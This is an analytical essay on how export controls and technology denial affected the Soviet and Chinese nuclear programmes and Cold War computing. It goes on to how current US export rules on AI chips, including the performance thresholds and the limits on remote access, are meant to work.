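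German equipment may have helped the Soviet project as much as German people did. One veteran of the project recalled that before 1945 Soviet physicists passed a single electrical meter from laboratory to laboratory, and "a vacuum pump was a rare treasure". After the German surrender, Soviet teams stripped factories and institutes of instruments, machinery and scientific journals. The control board at the test site contained two hundred relays from a German missile factory. Kurchatov's laboratory also bought $250,000 worth of instruments from the United States after May 1945. Much of this equipment reached the Soviet Union before American restrictions on pumps began in April 1946.

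Oleynikov concludes that German resources saved the Soviet programme up to five years, but he doesn't show how he derived the number. He refers to an American intelligence estimate that the Soviets would need ten years. They took four, and the six-year difference is close to his figure. If his figure comes from that difference, it attributes the forecast's whole error to German resources, although the forecasters had also underrated Soviet science, Soviet spies and Stalin.

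In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb project in some way in 1951. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium in East Germany, and at least another 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Many of the construction workers were prisoners. Holloway notes that the haste damaged the environment and the health of the workers, which Soviet managers neglected.

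### How long was the delay?

Historians agree that the uranium shortage mattered, but they are less ready to say how much. Gordin writes that the American hold on uranium "significantly hampered the Soviet project", but doesn't say how many months or years it added. Holloway considers uranium supply the most important difference between the Soviet and American projects. He also says that Groves's attempt to corner the market failed in the end. These judgements are compatible if the shortage hurt most in 1945 and 1946 and then eased.

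The numerical estimates measure delays that the Soviets avoided, rather than delays that denial caused. Khariton said Kurchatov believed that finding the German uranium oxide had saved a year, which suggests what tighter denial might have achieved. The other estimate is that without espionage the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. The two savings can't simply be added together, because the delays from lacking uranium and lacking the American design could have overlapped.

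A rough ceiling for the actual delay is six months. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. A Soviet programme of that length, counted from 20 August 1945, would have tested its bomb in February 1949, six months before the actual date. This ceiling may be too low, because the Soviets had three years of research behind them and a proven design to copy, and so might have beaten the American record if uranium had been plentiful.

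Denial could have caused a longer delay, since Kurchatov promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947 and missed that date by about two years. But Holloway thinks Kurchatov was too optimistic, and problems with the reactor and impure metal explain part of the slip. Kurchatov may also have known about the shortage and allowed for it when he made the promise, in which case the missed date would understate the delay from denial. Still, two years is a high estimate for denial alone. A delay of several months fits better with what the Soviets had in their warehouses, although the same evidence would also fit a delay close to zero.

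The controls on equipment probably contributed little of this. Lowenhaupt called their effect "problematical", and he had no obvious reason to play them down. He worked in the intelligence section that had pressed for them, and he says the Americans applied them as fast and as forcefully as they could. He claimed more firmly that the controls pushed Soviet-bloc industry into new products, which fits the history of calcium. According to Oleynikov, a workshop at Elektrostal produced its first calcium in November 1946, and the Soviets imported the rest from Germany until they opened their own large plant in 1950.

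Denial had a clearer effect on the bomb's cost. The Manhattan Project received much of its uranium ready-mined from the Congo, while the Soviet Union put some 300,000 people to work finding and mining its own. The scarcity of uranium may also have limited how many bombs the Soviets could make at first. Lowenhaupt learned in 1956 that the first Soviet plutonium reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, compared with about 250 for each American reactor at Hanford, Washington. A smaller reactor makes less plutonium, but shortages of money, machinery and experience could also have led the Soviets to start small.

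### Why American forecasts were too late

Americans had expected to keep their monopoly for longer. These are some of the forecasts collected by Gordin and Steury:

| Date | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years |
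| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years |
| October 1946 | CIA's forerunner | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

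Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list, yet he gave the longest estimates. Gordin finds that people with access to classified information tended to expect a later bomb, partly because they, unlike outsiders, knew about the hold on uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, also wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this had been a bad guess.

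The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as its analysts learned more. In 1946 they gave a three-year range, and they gradually came to favor the later dates in it. Steury thinks this was probably because they believed the embargo was working. In March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. They also thought that the shortage of rich ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists or from spying. Until at least 1950, they believed that Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project had brought no benefit. British intelligence reasoned similarly about ore, but predicted a date two and a half years earlier than the one the CIA considered most probable.

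The estimate of the earliest possible date was wrong for a simpler reason. In a report of 1 June 1947, American analysts wrote that the Soviets had enough uranium metal for at most a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. They concluded that at the Manhattan Project's pace, the Soviets could not have a bomb before January 1950. The Americans had taken about two years and seven and a half months to get from their first reactor to the Trinity test, and the same interval from June 1947 ends in mid-January 1950.

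But the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, five months before the report. Counting the same interval from that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test, so the analysts' method was sound apart from its starting date. Lowenhaupt writes that their guesses were running six months late. Their later estimates placed the first reactor in the second half of 1947, which moved the earliest date for a bomb to mid-1950.

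They had evidence that the programme was larger than they thought. By mid-1949 American and British intelligence had tracked enough shipments from Bitterfeld to calculate that the Soviets had a stockpile of 680 tons of distilled calcium. In the process the Soviets used, two atoms of calcium free one atom of uranium from its fluoride. An atom of uranium weighs about six times as much as an atom of calcium, so a ton of calcium could in theory produce nearly three tons of uranium. The analysts assumed about 2.2 tons, which allows for waste:

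680 tons of calcium × 2.2 ≈ 1,500 tons of uranium metal

The analysts' estimates of Soviet ore pointed to much less uranium, probably 850 tons and possibly 1,320. Either the Soviets were hoarding an expensive metal they could not use, or they had more ore than the Americans knew about. The analysts trusted the ore figures and allowed for only one large plutonium reactor in their main estimate.

The calcium figures came from the plant's own shipping records, and the ore figures were based on prewar geological surveys, which could not include later Soviet discoveries. The CIA told the president in July 1948 that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought, but six months later it reported that it still could not revise its estimates. After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the forecasts had depended entirely on geological reasoning about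 Soviet ore.

The difference between the two ore estimates mattered more for the size of a future Soviet arsenal than for the date of the first bomb. The first plutonium reactor needed 150 tons of uranium to start, and even the lower estimate, 850 tons, was more than five times that.

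## What did later Cold War denial achieve?

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly on the bomb and strengthened the case for denying the communist bloc a much wider range of goods. Over the next forty years, denial probably helped keep Soviet computing behind, although the Soviet economic system did more to hold it back. Denial was less effective at keeping bombs from governments that badly wanted them, because a first bomb requires only old technology, which gets easier to copy as a country's industry improves.

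### How CoCom worked and how its members loosened it

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. It had no treaty, and its founders may never have put their agreement in writing, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research arm of Congress, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). CoCom's officials met in Paris and kept their decisions secret.

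Members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, atomic energy and industrial goods. They rarely argued about the first two and mostly disputed the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines. Members embargoed some of these dual-use goods outright, allowed limited quantities of others, and let companies sell the rest if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them.

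A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, and every member had to agree to it. Members rarely refused. They turned down 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. These figures make the embargo look looser than it was, because companies had little reason to request exceptions they didn't expect to get.

Under the unanimity rule, Washington could block an ally's request but could not add an item to the list unless every ally agreed. It also could not force an ally to bring a case to Paris. Britain instead discussed its proposed sale of Harrier jets to China directly with other governments.

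Two researchers, Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre, estimated the length of the secret embargo list from published national lists and interviews. The OTA reproduces their counts, which include these:

| Date | Embargoed items |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list grew during the Korean War and shrank soon after it. According to Time's *TRADE*, the 1958 cut followed five months of argument. The cut freed civil aircraft, trucks, diesel engines and oil refinery equipment, and members also dropped all their quantity limits.

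The allies could press for these cuts because they no longer depended so heavily on American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. Under an American law, the Battle Act, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc could lose their aid. No president cut off aid under the act, and the OTA notes that this may have reflected a wish to avoid quarrels with the allies as much as the allies' compliance.

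The allies argued for longer over China. During the Korean War they set up a separate committee, ChinCom, and embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes this "China differential" as punishment for China's part in the war, whereas CoCom was meant for long-term competition with a superpower. After the war, the stricter rules were hard to defend because the Soviet Union could buy the extra items and send them on to China, and British and Japanese companies wanted the trade.

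Britain had already been using CoCom's exceptions procedure to sell China goods that it could sell to the Soviet bloc, as the minister Ian Harvey told the House of Commons (UK Parliament, *Trade with Russia and China*). At the end of May 1957, it stopped restricting exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet bloc, and other allies did the same. The United States kept its ban on trade with China. Many American businesspeople asked the government to reconsider, but Huang finds that they did not change its policy (*American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*). For any product that a British or Japanese company also made, the ban then cost American companies sales without denying China much.

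The allies loosened the controls over time, but they tightened them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The United States persuaded them to stop granting exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules happened during this stricter period and involved milling machines, which cut metal into shape. A machine that moves along many axes at once can give a ship's propeller a smoother, more complicated curve, and a smoother propeller is quieter. This matters most for submarines, because other navies find them by listening.

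In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell four nine-axis machine tools to a Soviet trade organisation for $17.4 million. Two years later it sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied computers and software to control the nine-axis machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains how the two companies got round CoCom's ban on tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two axes, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controllers were for these two-axis machines. Both ministries approved the exports, and the machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

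CoCom had no inspectors, so it depended on each government to check its own exporters. In this case officials believed false paperwork, and the sale came to light only years later. By one account, an employee of the small Japanese firm that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. By another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines were getting quieter. Japan then banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. A court convicted the company and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year time limit for prosecuting them over the machines had passed.

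Toshiba Machine was one of several offenders. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The Soviets therefore obtained many more machines than the eight that caused the scandal.

It is much less certain how much the eight machines helped the Soviet navy. King's College London cites claims that the sale cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use. Toshiba said the Soviets already had similar French equipment, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. The Soviets had begun launching quieter submarines in the late 1970s, before the Toshiba machines arrived, so the machines can't explain the whole improvement.

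### Why Soviet computers trailed

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories built many kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, a family of large and small machines announced in April 1964 that all ran the same software. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to produce a family of its own, and by the end of 1969 officials had chosen to copy IBM's, mainly so that Soviet users could run the huge stock of programs already written for IBM machines. Sergei Lebedev, the leading Soviet computer designer, opposed the choice.

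IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965. The first Soviet copies came out in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Some of that lag came from the decision to copy, because engineers can't start copying a machine until they can study it.

Estimates of the Soviet lag in chips varied. In the mid-1980s American officials commonly said that the Soviets were about five years behind, down from ten or more in the early 1970s, and attributed much of this gain to stolen and smuggled Western technology. They were arguing for tighter controls at the time, so they had a reason to stress how much that technology had helped. Estimates of the lag in large computers were usually longer.

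If the officials were right that the lag shrank as more Western technology got through, then keeping that technology out must have caused some of the lag. Chipmaking equipment was especially hard to replace. The encyclopedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* notes that smuggled computers came without the manufacturer's help and often with unreliable documentation. Soviet engineers therefore got less use from them than Western customers got from the computers they bought.

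But the Soviet bloc could buy a good deal legally. The value of computer sales that CoCom approved as exceptions rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, according to the OTA. American companies led the world in computers, and the United States asked for about half of all exceptions. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of an American Sperry-Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the following April, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

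Chipmaking technology also reached the Soviet bloc. The OTA thought French semiconductor technology sold to Poland had probably already helped Soviet manufacturers. American intelligence analysts later reported that Toshiba had sold a complete chip factory to Czechoslovakia in 1979 and a more advanced production line to East Germany in 1986, according to congressional sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*.

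Central planning held back Soviet computing in ways that imports could not fix. Soviet factories earned bonuses by meeting output targets, which gave managers little reason to improve a design, write software or repair machines after delivery. Several ministries ran rival computer programmes. Soviet designers could still do impressive work. Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, carried out about a million operations a second, but Soviet industry built only about 350 of them in roughly two decades.

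Western European companies could buy almost everything that CoCom withheld from the Soviets, yet they still lost much of their home market to IBM. A Soviet industry with the same access would very likely have trailed too, and by more, because it had no competitors at home to force it to improve. ChinaTalk's history concludes that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked. That is fair if the aim was to keep the Soviets behind, but it doesn't follow that CoCom was the main reason they were behind. Central planning and the decision to copy Western designs probably account for more of the lag in computers than CoCom does. CoCom's share was probably larger in chips than in computers, but nobody can reliably say how many years of either lag it caused.

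### China's bomb after the Soviet withdrawal

China's bomb programme began with generous Soviet help. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own. On 20 June 1959 Soviet leaders told China by letter that they would not send the sample, and in the summer of 1960 they recalled their experts. The Chinese named their bomb project "596", after the year and month of the letter. They tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the experts left.

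By the time of the break, the Soviets had given China a research reactor, trained many of its nuclear scientists and helped it find and mine uranium. Most importantly, they had supplied the design and much of the equipment for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through thousands of barriers full of tiny holes. The lighter isotope, which a bomb needs, passes through slightly faster.

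American officials did not know how far this had gone. In December 1959 C. L. Marshall of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that China would not have gaseous diffusion "for many years to come", according to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012). The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964.

Chinese engineers had to finish the Lanzhou plant and get it running without Soviet advisers, make the uranium gas it needed, and replace parts that had never arrived. Soviet specialists had described a bomb to Chinese scientists in 1958, but the Chinese did the detailed design themselves. They chose implosion, the method of the American plutonium bomb, and used enriched uranium because their plutonium reactor was not ready.

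The sample bomb might not have saved much time, because China had no weapon-grade uranium until nine months before the test. Losing the engineers who knew how to run an enrichment plant probably caused more delay. The withdrawal also came during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialisation, which would have slowed the project in any case. A delay of a year or two is plausible, but only a guess.

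Chinese officials now present the episode as proof that foreign pressure makes China self-reliant. They call it "Two Bombs, One Satellite", after the nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite China developed in those years. Xi Jinping has repeatedly urged scientists to show the same spirit. In a June 2024 speech quoted by Williams, he complained of foreign control over key technologies and called science "the front line and main battlefield of international competition".

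China's bomb is a weaker precedent for self-reliance than this account suggests. China did a great deal alone after 1960, but it started with a plant that the Soviet Union had designed and largely equipped. By the time the Soviets cut off help, they had already supplied the part that was hardest to replace.

### Kemp's centrifuges

Bomb-makers no longer need a plant like Lanzhou because they can use gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, which pushes the heavier isotope towards the wall and leaves more of the lighter one near the centre. Each machine separates only a little, so operators connect many in a series called a cascade. Groves had abandoned centrifuges during the war because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner, later helped the Soviets develop a much simpler model that ran reliably. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited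 him to reproduce it in Virginia.

The American government soon realised how easily others might do the same. In 1960 its contractor Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could make enriched uranium for a bomb in about five years. It estimated six and a half years for Israel or Brazil, and eight for Cuba or Egypt with outside help. A small secret plant would fit in a modest building and need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion. When Union Carbide then built centrifuges itself, a team of no more than fifteen people mastered the technology and had a cascade running within fifteen months.

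R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear scientist who had advised the State Department, studied this history to ask whether technology controls could still prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. The technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

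Kemp's explanation is that the task stayed the same while countries became more capable. In a passage quoted by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he wrote that nuclear weapons technology has "remained static", whereas ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. The former British diplomat Jenkins reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that, according to Kemp's study, 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants had built them without outside help. Kemp concludes that governments should spend less effort on controlling technology and more on the reasons states want a bomb.

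James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, is less ready to give up on controls. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, he accepts that more states will be able to develop the technology themselves, but argues that enriching uranium on a meaningful scale still costs a few hundred million dollars or more. A plant able to supply one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, according to a passage from Kemp's article reproduced in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Acton's includes developing the technology and Kemp's is for the plant.

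Kemp's sample is also limited because many of the states that developed centrifuges alone were industrial countries, including Italy and Sweden, that never built a bomb. Their success shows that a competent engineering team can build centrifuges, but the United States was not trying very hard to stop them. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, which it had more reason to stop, all used designs that originated with Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. They might have managed without these designs, but their programs don't show that they could have.

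Iraq is a better test of what a state can do with published information. It began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old American design that had never been secret. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, by early 1988 its engineers were having trouble making parts and running test machines, and they turned to a German company for help. Kemp accepts that a government must still know how to run a research programme, that Libya and possibly Iraq did not, and that controls can make such weaknesses worse.

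Kemp also accepts that controls can delay any state, because its engineers have to develop the machines themselves and find their own mistakes. His evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that controls can stop a determined state than against the idea that they can delay one. Pakistan is the clearest case of a determined state overcoming controls, but even it did not face denial at full strength. Its scientist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s, and within a few years Pakistan had bought the equipment it needed from several foreign suppliers. The National Security Archive calls the American attempt to stop Pakistan "half-hearted", because Washington had other Cold War priorities.

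## What do the American controls on AI chips forbid?

Anyone who wants to send China an AI chip above a set level of performance needs an American licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse one for the most powerful chips. The controls also cover the memory and machines that China would need to make such chips itself and, since November 2026, large amounts of rented computing power. BIS has mostly tightened the rules since 2022. The main exception came in January 2026, when it made it possible for China to buy chips as fast as those it had originally barred.

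### Six layers of control

A ban on finished chips alone would have left China free to buy the machines and make its own. BIS therefore aimed the 2022 and 2023 rules at both buying advanced chips and making them. Later rules closed further routes, and the controls now have six layers:

| Layer | What it is meant to stop | Who holds the chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Chinese companies buying the best processors | The United States, where Nvidia and AMD design them, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes them |
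| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Chinese designers giving their own processors fast memory | South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, with the American company Micron as the third large maker |
| Chipmaking tools | Chinese factories producing advanced chips | The Netherlands for lithography; the United States and Japan for most other machines |
| Foreign-made goods that use American technology | Foreign companies supplying what American ones may not | The United States, whose tools and software nearly every advanced chip factory uses |
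| Listed companies | Particular Chinese organisations getting controlled goods | Whichever country makes the goods |
| Remote access | Chinese companies renting abroad the chips they cannot import | The United States, through its hold on the chips inside the data centres |

The limits on chipmaking tools depend on what the buyer's factory makes. The 2022 rule covered factories producing logic chips, the kind that calculate, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or finer. These names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. The rule set separate limits for memory chips. The Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its EUV machines, and it has never let the company ship one to China.

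The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it. The chip would never enter the United States, but TSMC's factories use American machines and software. BIS has withdrawn most of its 2025 regulation, the *AI Diffusion Rule*, but it kept the part that applies American law to foreign-made items that pass two tests, one about the product and the other about its destination. TSMC would therefore need an American licence to deliver the chip.

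### How the rules measure a chip

In October 2022 BIS set two limits, one on a chip's processing performance and the other, 600 gigabytes a second, on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both. Nvidia could no longer sell the A100 and H100 to China, so it responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

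A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and based the test on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The formula doubles this number because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many chips can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the formula gives both the same score. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. BIS ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

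Nvidia's published speeds already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so they need only multiplying by the bit length. At 16 bits, the fastest version of the H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second and the H20 does 148 trillion:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The 2023 rule caught every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 scored over three times that. For slower chips BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. Without it, a Chinese buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each stayed below 4,800. The limits for data-centre chips worked like this:

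| TPP | Performance density at which the controls applied |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

For some chips in the lower two rows, exporters could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

The H20's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. Its TPP of 2,368 put it in the bottom row, where that density was below the limit. If its TPP had been 32 points higher, it would have been in the next row up, where its density would have been well over the limit. The margin is so small that there is little doubt Nvidia designed the chip to fit the rule.

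TPP, the rule's main measure, measures how fast a chip calculates but not how fast it reads from memory. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters more for running a model than for training it, because a model must read its parameters from memory again for each word it produces. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training but a good chip for serving users.

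### From finished chips to memory and foreign factories

The October 2023 package also extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), so a Chinese cloud company could no longer avoid the rules by having its chips delivered to a branch in Singapore.

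BIS also added 13 entities, two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In December 2024 BIS targeted the parts and tools that China needed to make its own AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) says the aims were to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and created two more foreign direct product rules, one for chipmaking tools and the other for certain companies on the Entity List. It also added 140 entities to the list, according to *Commerce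 Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

The memory limit covered every type of HBM then in production, but only as a separate part. A processor with HBM attached counted as a processor, so China could still import the memory inside an H20 but could not buy the same memory for its own chips.

The most ambitious rule never came into use. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different privileges. It would also have controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the weight controls would have applied to closed models, whose developers keep the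 weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. That rule had absorbed part of the 2023 requirement about Chinese subsidiaries, so some exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. BIS did not publish an answer until 31 May 2026, when it said the requirement still applied.

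A less famous rule from the same week in January 2025 stayed in force. It addressed a weakness in the controls on foundries, which often know only what a customer tells them about a chip's purpose. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and chip-packaging companies to make further checks. They had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise, for instance because BIS had approved the designer or a trusted packaging company had vouched for the finished chip.

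### The H20 and H200

The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, when Nvidia told investors that the government now required one. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. BIS had imposed it in a letter to Nvidia, without changing the published TPP thresholds. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But by then Chinese regulators were steering state-backed buyers away from the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

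In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200 as well. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but more and faster memory, which makes it better than a chip BIS had barred since 2022. Tom's Hardware puts the H200's performance at about six times the H20's, but understates it by describing it as approaching the H100's.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips below two thresholds, officials would now decide case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse. These are the thresholds, with approximate figures for four chips:

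| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| **Threshold** | **Below 21,000** | **Below 6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The TPP threshold is just above the score of AMD's chip, so BIS probably chose it to admit that chip and the H200 but not the Blackwell generation. BIS also included memory bandwidth this time.

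An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to qualify for case-by-case review:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States.
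- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chip's specifications there before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The volume condition would allow large exports. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. But meeting all the conditions only means that officials will consider an application, and they can still refuse it. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

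The new policy also covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse, so the company may find it easier to get permission for chips in China than in Malaysia.

The US government collects a 25 per cent duty on each chip when it enters the country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States for inspection before going on to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a higher tariff on chips that meet the same performance thresholds accompanied the rule. Taxing the chips as imports has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports.

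Few H200s seem to have reached China under this system. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal". In November, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) still described Nvidia as having lost access to the Chinese market. American policy was only one possible reason, because Chinese regulators had considered limiting imports and Nvidia had moved much of its production to newer chips.

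### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not import, because BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power to a foreign customer was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this advice in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS changed this with the rule it released in mid-November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, although the Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately. Chips already on their way had 30 days to complete the journey under the old rules.

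Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s, which agrees with the formula:

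12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

That is enough for research and small services, but far fewer chips than a company needs to train a frontier model. The limit is stricter in one respect than the diffusion rule, which would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

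BIS anticipated several ways round the limit. A company can't stay under it by dividing 3,000 chips among four sites if the sites share work as a single system, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". A Chinese company also can't avoid it by hiring a firm elsewhere to train a model for it on the same chips, because indirect access counts. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than the limit to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence.

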